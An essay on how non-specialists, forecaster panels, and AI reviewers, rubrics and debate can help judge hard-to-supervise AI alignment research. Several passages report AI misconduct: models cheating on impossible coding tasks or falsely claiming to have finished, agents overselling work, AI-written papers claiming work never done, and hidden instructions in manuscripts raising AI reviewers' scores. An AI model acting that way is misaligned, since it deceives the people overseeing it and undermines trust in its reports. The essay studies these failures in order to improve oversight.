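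Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when people's judgements of the results are systematically flawed. In the deception paper, calculating the confidence interval is a crisp task, but deciding what the test shows about the model's behaviour in the outside world is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise.

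Many sciences can tolerate poor judgement because later experiments correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers can't count on such correction, because they can't safely test whether a powerful model would act against people's intentions when it could do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. If they interpret the results too optimistically, they may discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

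More years in the field would not solve this problem, because researchers cannot learn from outcomes that nobody has seen yet. They do get feedback on current models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, according to Bowkis and colleagues. But methods that work on these models may fail on more capable ones.

Combining results is hard to supervise too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim. As an invented example, suppose each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate of scheming, sees ten reassuring results and treats them as independent will lower that estimate to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, in which case a scheming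 model would pass each test as often as a harmless one. The estimate should then be about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher.

Specialists are more likely to notice that several papers use the same technique or make the same assumption, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that researchers will not know about some of these connections.

### How training for approval hides errors

Developers train AI agents partly on people's ratings of the agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training will concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

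Suppose an agent's papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 in total. Training then reduces each kind by the percentage that reviewers catch, which leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones in the new papers. Reviewers will catch an average of 4.5 of each kind, or 18% of all the errors, down from half. Because they now find 9 errors instead of 50, the number of errors seems to have fallen by 82%, although it has only halved.

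Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to do so more, because agents' training optimises more heavily for approval. They also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might put "scheming test" in a file name and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The evidence that errors will collect in reviewers' blind spots is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience that AI systems often oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. These cases show that AI systems sometimes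 make poor work look good, but people caught them, so they provide little evidence about the errors that people miss.

To measure missed errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, as in the trials that planted errors in medical manuscripts. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Including non-specialists in the second team would be useful. If an agent has learned to satisfy specialists, another specialist may miss the same errors, while a statistician or programmer from outside the field might notice some of them.

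### Knowing how earlier methods failed

Specialists who get little feedback on their judgements lack one source of advantage over non-specialists, but that doesn't make non-specialists right. If nobody has been able to learn whether a test measures deception, a specialist and a journalist may both be close to guessing. Their similar accuracy would then be no reason to trust either of them.

Specialists can reply that they have learned from other people's failures, even if they never found out which of their own reviews were right. Someone who has worked on deception may remember a training method that seemed to make models honest until researchers realised that the models had recognised that they were being tested. She would know to check the new paper for the same problem.

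This knowledge has limits too. Levy describes a biologist who dismisses whole lines of research as dead ends because others in her field have abandoned them. She avoids repeating old mistakes, but she is relying on their judgement, and they may have given up too soon. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole fields have refused to accept well-supported ideas.

Specialists can pass some of what they know to others. When researchers asked nurses how they recognised infections in newborns, the nurses couldn't explain it. The researchers then asked about particular cases and identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers used these findings to create a training programme for new nurses.

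Someone could interview alignment researchers about failed methods in the same way and turn the answers into questions for non-specialist reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing aids like this on tasks that specialists can judge easily and non-specialists can't, with the specialists' answers as the answer key. A list of past failures would be most useful when a new paper repeats one of them, and much less useful when the paper fails in a way the specialists have never seen.

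## Combining several raters and choosing them by track record

Most of the comparisons so far were between individual raters. Someone checking a claim can also ask several people and combine their answers, or find out who has been right before and ask them. Either approach can make non-specialists as accurate as a specialist, but both work badly when everyone makes the same mistake.

### What averaging removes

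Suppose several raters estimate what share of a model's answers will be deceptive in a new test. Each estimate misses the true share by

error = b + e

Here *b* is a bias the whole group shares, such as expecting training methods to work better than they do. The remainder, *e*, varies between raters and between claims. It averages zero, and its standard deviation, *s*, measures its typical size. The correlation *r* measures how closely two raters' remainders match on the same claim, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together.

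The average of *n* estimates misses by *b* plus the average of the *n* remainders. Since the remainders are zero on average, the expected square of this miss is b² plus the variance of the averaged remainder. The sum of *n* remainders has a variance of ns² from the individual remainders plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives

expected squared error = b² + s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

Adding raters shrinks only the term that contains (1 − r)/n. The bias and the correlated part of the error, b² + rs², stay the same regardless of the number of raters.

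In an invented example, non-specialists have twice the specialists' bias and more scattered estimates:

| Raters | b | s | r | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 specialist | 0.05 | 0.20 | – | 0.0425 |
| 3 specialists | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.0185 |
| 1 non-specialist | 0.10 | 0.30 | – | 0.1000 |
| 10 non-specialists | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0271 |
| Unlimited non-specialists | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0190 |
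| 10 non-specialists | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.0595 |

Four non-specialists with a correlation of 0.1 are enough to beat the single specialist, and ten beat her easily, although each alone would do much worse than she does. But no number of them can match three specialists, because their combined error never falls below 0.019.

If the non-specialists' correlation *r* is 0.5, the average of ten of them has a larger error than the single specialist. Recruiting more wouldn't change this, since even an unlimited crowd would have an error of 0.055. With these values of *b* and *s*, a large crowd can be more accurate than she is only if *r* is below about 0.36.

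Members of real groups share much of their error. In DellaVigna and Pope's button-pressing study, averaging the academics' forecasts cut the typical error by almost half, which suggests that roughly 30% of their squared error was common to the group. An organiser can make raters' errors less correlated by recruiting people with different backgrounds and, as in structured elicitation, collecting private estimates before any discussion. Discussion may raise the correlation because people copy one another, but it can still improve the average if someone contributes a fact the others missed.

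### Majority votes

Committees often vote instead of averaging. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analyzed votes in which each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. He proved that if *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority's accuracy approaches zero.

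Hoogeveen's laypeople, who read only a description of each study, were right 59% of the time. That figure is an average over claims, and people may do well on some claims and worse than chance on others. Putting 0.59 into the theorem therefore doesn't show that a majority of 101 such people would be right 97% of the time.

Suppose that 80% of people are right about each of 58 claims out of 100. The other 42 claims appeal to a mistaken intuition, and only 30% of people are right about each of them. The average accuracy is still 59%, but majorities do much worse than the simple calculation suggests:

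| Number of voters | Accuracy if all claims are equally hard | Accuracy if 42 of 100 claims mislead most people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 73% | 61% |
| 101 | 97% | 58% |

A large crowd gets almost all of the 58 easier claims right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is about 58%. One person picked at random does slightly better because they have a 30% chance of getting each misleading claim right.

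Wang's online workers came close to this. Their average forecast was that every study would replicate, so adding more workers of the same kind would have made the wrong answers on the 53 that failed more certain. In the COVID-19 study, combining the beginners' first estimates in small groups made them less accurate, though this could be chance because there were so few claims.

A good overall record doesn't rule out such errors on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

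### Finding people who are often right

Choosing raters by their past accuracy can reduce bias and scatter in the ratings. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2011. Each year, the project called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. If they had just been lucky, their scores would have fallen back to the average.

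A few good raters can be better than a crowd that includes them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between professional forecasters and forecasting bots. On a scale where zero means a tie with the professionals, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots added more error than averaging removed.

The main difficulty in choosing raters by track record is telling skill from luck. In Wilson's contest, the professionals beat the ten best bots, but their lead was small relative to the variation between questions. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

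A short test has the same problem. Suppose 100 people answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and each person has a 60% chance of getting each question right. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them will get 17 or more right, a score of at least 85%, by luck.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 raters are better and have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. If the organiser accepts everyone who gets at least 15 out of 20, about eight of the better raters and ten of the ordinary ones will pass. With 150 questions and a pass mark of 100 correct answers, about 17 of the better raters and five of the ordinary ones will pass. An organiser needs about 140 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a particular 70% rater is better than 60%.

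Fewer than 140 questions may be enough if raters give probabilities, because the score then reflects their confidence. A short trial can also work when many candidates don't understand the task, as DellaVigna and Pope's single trial question did. But the questions have to be independent. If all 140 depend on how fast AI improves, a person who guesses that correctly will do well on most of them, and the test is little better than one question.

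### Specialists and superforecasters on AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between specialists and people with a proven record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biological threats. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

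Superforecasters, who are non-specialists with a good forecasting record, were about as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its third percentile.

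On AI, however, the specialists did better. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened. The first three rows are tests for language models, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
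| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more. If the four outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

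The AI experts may also have been right because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and progress in AI was fast. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but progress was slow and their forecasts were further from the truth. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof that experts have deeper insight.

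Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where a forecast of little change is often right. Many of the tournament's questions were similar, in that they were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. This is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or another that extended the existing trend. AI benchmarks did not fit this pattern, so a good record on world affairs was less useful for predicting them.

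Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. However, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend.

### A standing panel and what has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. Its 339 experts include economists and policy researchers as well as leading computer scientists and AI company staff, so not all of them specialize in AI. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between these types of expert, but found that experts predicted faster progress than the public in 71% of 68 forecasts and slower in 21%.

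Several of the events have now happened, some of them early. FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a PhD student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

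Todd, who is on the panel, compared a range of such forecasts with what happened. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. But most forecasters predicted no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he agrees that there has been none. His comparison is less systematic than the tournament's scoring because he chose which forecasts to discuss.

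On these questions, the company leaders' predictions were closer than the independent experts', even though the leaders had an obvious interest in predicting rapid progress. This doesn't fit Goldman's advice to trust experts who have less to gain from their conclusions. The leaders may have known more about unreleased models, or their interest may have biased them in the right direction this time.

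Superforecasters, who have proven track records, have since changed their views more than the experts. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in the first survey and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters who answered both times raised their average rating by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

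The same survey asked about a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task a model can complete at least 80% of the time, judging a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The groups differed more about when the figure would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

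Some of the best benchmark forecasts came from a less eminent group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd gave the expert panel a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, a year later, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

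These people were unusually interested in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this were no more accurate than the others, so the expectation doesn't explain the group's accuracy. They were wrong about other things, such as the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies at the end of 2025, which they expected to be $16 billion and which was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that they had better data to extrapolate from for benchmarks than for effects in the wider world.

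### An error that every group made

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. People had solved one by 2025. That summer, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve it. Experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave largely similar answers.

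In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several computer programs the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

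Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one alone doesn't show that the forecasts were unreasonable. Some panelists were also partly predicting how long the prize's rules would delay official recognition. But other forecasts were wrong in the same direction. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers in which the median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

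When specialists, proven forecasters and the public all give about the same low estimate, combining their estimates can't correct it. Choosing individuals might have helped, because a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, but an organiser would have needed a way to recognise those experts in advance. General accuracy wasn't enough, because when Murphy and colleagues divided the public by their accuracy in earlier forecasting studies, neither the more accurate nor the less accurate members systematically expected faster AI progress.

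Similarly, participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk that AI or other threats would cause a catastrophe by 2100. A record of short-term forecasts therefore gives little guidance about whose long-term estimates to believe. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees by then that AI matches human abilities in general. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

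### What a panel costs

Panels take a lot of people's time. The panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and 277 answered the one that included the Millennium problems, which comes to roughly 200 hours for five main questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

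Whether non-specialists are cheaper depends on how much accuracy the organiser needs. In the invented example above, with a correlation of 0.1 in both groups, four non-specialists do slightly better than one specialist, but it takes 15 to match two. If a specialist charges five times as much as a non-specialist, four non-specialists cost less than one specialist, but 15 cost more than two. Adding more non-specialists of the same kind eventually achieves little. Going from ten to 100 lowers the expected squared error from 0.0271 to 0.0198, while three specialists reach 0.0185.

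Testing candidates can take longer than judging the claims. At nine minutes a question, about the pace of the panel's experts, a 140-question test would take 21 hours per candidate, or 2,100 hours for 100 candidates. Few organisations would pay for that to evaluate one paper. Testing makes more sense for a panel that judges claims regularly, because each judgement that someone later checks adds to its members' records without further testing.

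The questions also need known answers that the candidates haven't seen. Past replications can provide some of these questions. The second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge had 130 claims, almost enough for the test described here, but they came from social and behavioural science. The superforecasters' results on AI suggest that a record in one field may not carry over to another, so an organiser choosing people to judge safety research would want the test to include at least some AI claims.

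Automated forecasters could make panels much cheaper. Alexander writes that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. An organiser could run one model hundreds of times for less than a specialist's fee, but the runs are likely to share many mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

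## AI models as reviewers and as aids to non-specialists

Besides forecasting whether a claim will hold up, an AI model can review a paper or help a person review it. A model that reviews alone needs only good judgement, but one that helps a person must also leave that person better informed, which even a very capable model can fail to do.

### Scientists rate the reviewers

Researchers have mostly tested AI reviewers by checking whether their scores or recommendations match those of human reviewers. This is a weak test when specialists disagree as often as the NeurIPS committees did. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split reviews into separate criticisms and had scientists from the relevant subfields judge each one. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms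 came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and search the web.

The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues called a criticism "fully positive" if it got the top rating on all three.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
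|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of criticisms rated fully positive than the best human reviewer of each paper, and the other two models roughly matched that reviewer. All three models made more incorrect points than the best human, but their correct points were more often important.

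The models' instructions probably helped them by limiting them to five criticisms per paper, since a reviewer with such a limit will tend to leave out trivial ones. Human reviewers had no limit and made about nine each. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got more useful points from the human. The models' advantage also depends on the ratings of significance, which scientists agreed on least. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for its correctness.

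### Which criticisms a non-specialist can check

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, and a non-specialist who receives such a review has to work out which ones. Judging by the scientists' written comments, some errors seem easy to spot and others very hard.

In 37 comments, scientists complained that a model had said something was missing from a paper when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it in a passage that a patient layperson could have found.

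The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but CERN researchers keep such information internal and rarely publish it. A non-specialist who checked this criticism would find it accurate and might take it more seriously than a physicist would.

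But specialists can be too forgiving of their own field's habits. Most of the AI benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed leave out uncertainty estimates, and a reviewer who doesn't know that this is normal may be more useful for judging such a paper than one who does.

Scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods (45 comments), and also praised them for reading the code (28 comments). One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper with its code, and admitted to rarely doing this because it takes so long. These checks mostly require task expertise, so an AI reviewer could supply much of the task expertise a non-specialist lacks, but it is a less reliable substitute for subject expertise.

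### Adding more AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues also paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI models, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans.

A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human had raised, almost the same as a second human (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising any given point, the three would have raised

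1 − (1 − 0.27)³ ≈ 61%

Part of the shortfall arises because some faults are easier to notice than others, but the models probably also share blind spots, which limits the value of adding more models. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is more useful. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched none made by a human, and 82% of these were correct.

An AI review can also make human reviews more alike. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) argues that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may repeat its mistakes and investigate the same things, so an editor may learn more by giving it to only one of them. Gans suggests that journals test this by randomly varying who receives the assessment and measuring how much reviewers disagree. This test doesn't require knowing how good the papers are.

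Newer models have not been better in every respect. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, in which an AI model rates the criticisms. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the good points that humans made, compared with 32% for GPT-5.2, although more of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good. When GPT-5.4 could make 15 criticisms instead of five, it raised 42%. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

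However, the automatic ratings seem too generous. They were fully positive for 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists' ratings were fully positive for 60%. The test also came too early to include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it may understate what AI reviewers can now do.

### Agreement with paid evaluators

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and much the same instructions in a single prompt. On 45 papers, the rank correlation between the model's overall scores and the average human score was 0.52. The correlation between two individual human evaluators was 0.43.

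This comparison flatters the model, because an average of several people is less noisy than one person's score. If papers have *k* evaluators each and the correlation between any two evaluators is *ρ*, then

correlation with one evaluator = correlation with the average × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

Papers had 1.9 evaluators on average, so the corrected figure is about 0.44. The model therefore agreed with a human expert about as well as another expert would. With so few papers, the true figures could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between humans is 0.13 to 0.66.

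GPT-5 Pro gave higher scores than the human evaluators on average (81 compared with 74), and it avoided very high and very low scores. It raised nearly all of the evaluators' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others.

A model can match experts' scores without evaluating the research. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, found that AI models could predict the scores that university departments gave to published articles moderately well from the title and abstract alone. The researchers called this a guess rather than an evaluation, and judged the models' written reports less insightful than the experts'. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports that models working from titles and abstracts could separate articles that experts had recommended from other articles,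 but struggled to distinguish finer levels of quality.

Guesses like these could help someone decide what to read first, but they would be much less useful for catching a well-written paper with a serious flaw in its methods. Authors may also try to influence an AI reviewer directly. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite simulated reviews in which invisible instructions in a manuscript raised its scores.

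### Rubrics

Before anyone reviews a paper, a specialist can also help by writing a rubric, which is a list of conditions the work must meet. Someone else, or an AI model, can then check whether the work meets them.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to judge AI-written papers on 15 open research problems, which have no known answers to compare against. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and described what a successful follow-up would have to show. An AI model turned their descriptions into rubrics and instructions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the result.

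Some edits replaced a judgement call with a criterion anyone could check. One draft required a new method to do better than older methods on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The highest standard in the final version required it to match the older methods' accuracy on four of the five, with at most half as many measurements on each.

Each problem had two rubrics. One covered the research, including whether the paper and code were complete, whether the researchers had run the required comparisons and whether the results met the scientist's targets. The other covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the experiment logs. Nine AI agents wrote a total of 135 papers, and GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times.

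No paper met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity rubric. In 90 cases the paper and its code did not match, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. A reviewer needs the code and logs to find these problems, but often doesn't need to know much physics.

To check the grading, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers and split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms. The last column below, which combines the two before it, gives the share of all criticisms that the rubric covered and on which the AI grader agreed with the scientist.

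| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, if covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The rubrics worked best for the question they were written for. They were much less useful for judging scientific quality, where the AI grader missed or disagreed with about half of what the scientists said.

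For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric covered this, but GPT-6 Astra gave the paper a high mark for comparing its method with many earlier ones. The scientist thought these comparisons failed to justify the method, which is hard to recognise without understanding the field.

Because every paper failed, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a grader using the rubrics would recognise a good one. The grader was also an AI model, so it is less clear how well human non-specialists would do. Chauvin's junior researchers did best with checklist questions that had a definite answer on the page. Someone writing a rubric for a safety paper should therefore probably ask for specific things, such as the number of test questions or the results for every model tested, and leave it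 to a specialist to interpret the results.

### Debate between two models

Specialists can't write a rubric for every claim, and as AI models become more capable, they may make claims that no available specialist can judge. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed dealing with this through debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides which is right.

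Suppose that in the invented paper on deceptive answers, the questions asked after training were easier than those asked before it. A non-specialist who reads only a defence of the paper may never think of this. In a debate, the model arguing against the paper helps its case by pointing it out, and the judge can then compare the two sets of questions. If the objection is false, the other model helps its case by explaining why. The judge therefore only has to check whether a particular flaw is real, which is easier than finding it, though this relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

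In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that, in this setup, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. They also tested a single adviser arguing for an answer that was right half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

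Most reviewers of a research paper can read the same paper as the model, so experiments that don't hide a text from participants are more relevant to them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement. Some then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Everyone then chose again.

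Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that people can rely on debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made everyone doubt their first answer and guess, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which would account for over half of the gain. Each condition had roughly 100 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the final 57.6% runs from about 48% to 67%, and the judges may have done no better than chance.

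Pooling people's answers improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues used a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement. Participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they gave only 28% of the answers. An organiser could accept these answers and send the remaining claims to a specialist.

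Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is less promising. Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate, but it made no reliable difference for most.

### When deferring to the model works better

Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help with an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked 192 people four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, talked to the model and answered again, knowing that it was usually but not always right.

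Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

In a second study, participants read longer answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received guidance from the model on what to look up, but the guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

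In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Much of the original benefit may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, which may not be true of non-specialists judging a technical claim.

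### Evidence without a verdict

A model can also find relevant evidence and let the person decide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Online workers who weren't trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate. They were right 75% of the time individually and 81% by majority vote, while an AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time.

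The AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. It was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority of the workers was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the workers' answers for these sentences, which were 14.6% of the total, and the AI's answers for the rest, where it was right about 92.4% of the time. Overall accuracy was

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%

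Combining the AI and the workers was better than using either alone. Non-specialists can therefore be useful even when a model is better on average, as long as the model tends to be less confident where it is more likely to be wrong.

Jain and colleagues then gave workers different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Without help, individuals were right 69% of the time. Search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict, or showing its arguments for both answers as a debate, did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no help.

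Whether the AI's own verdict was right explains the difference. When it was right, workers who saw the reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate, compared with 71% for those without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than those without help, by 21 points. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so the 14-point gain and the 21-point loss cancelled out. Workers who saw only the evidence gained 8 points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

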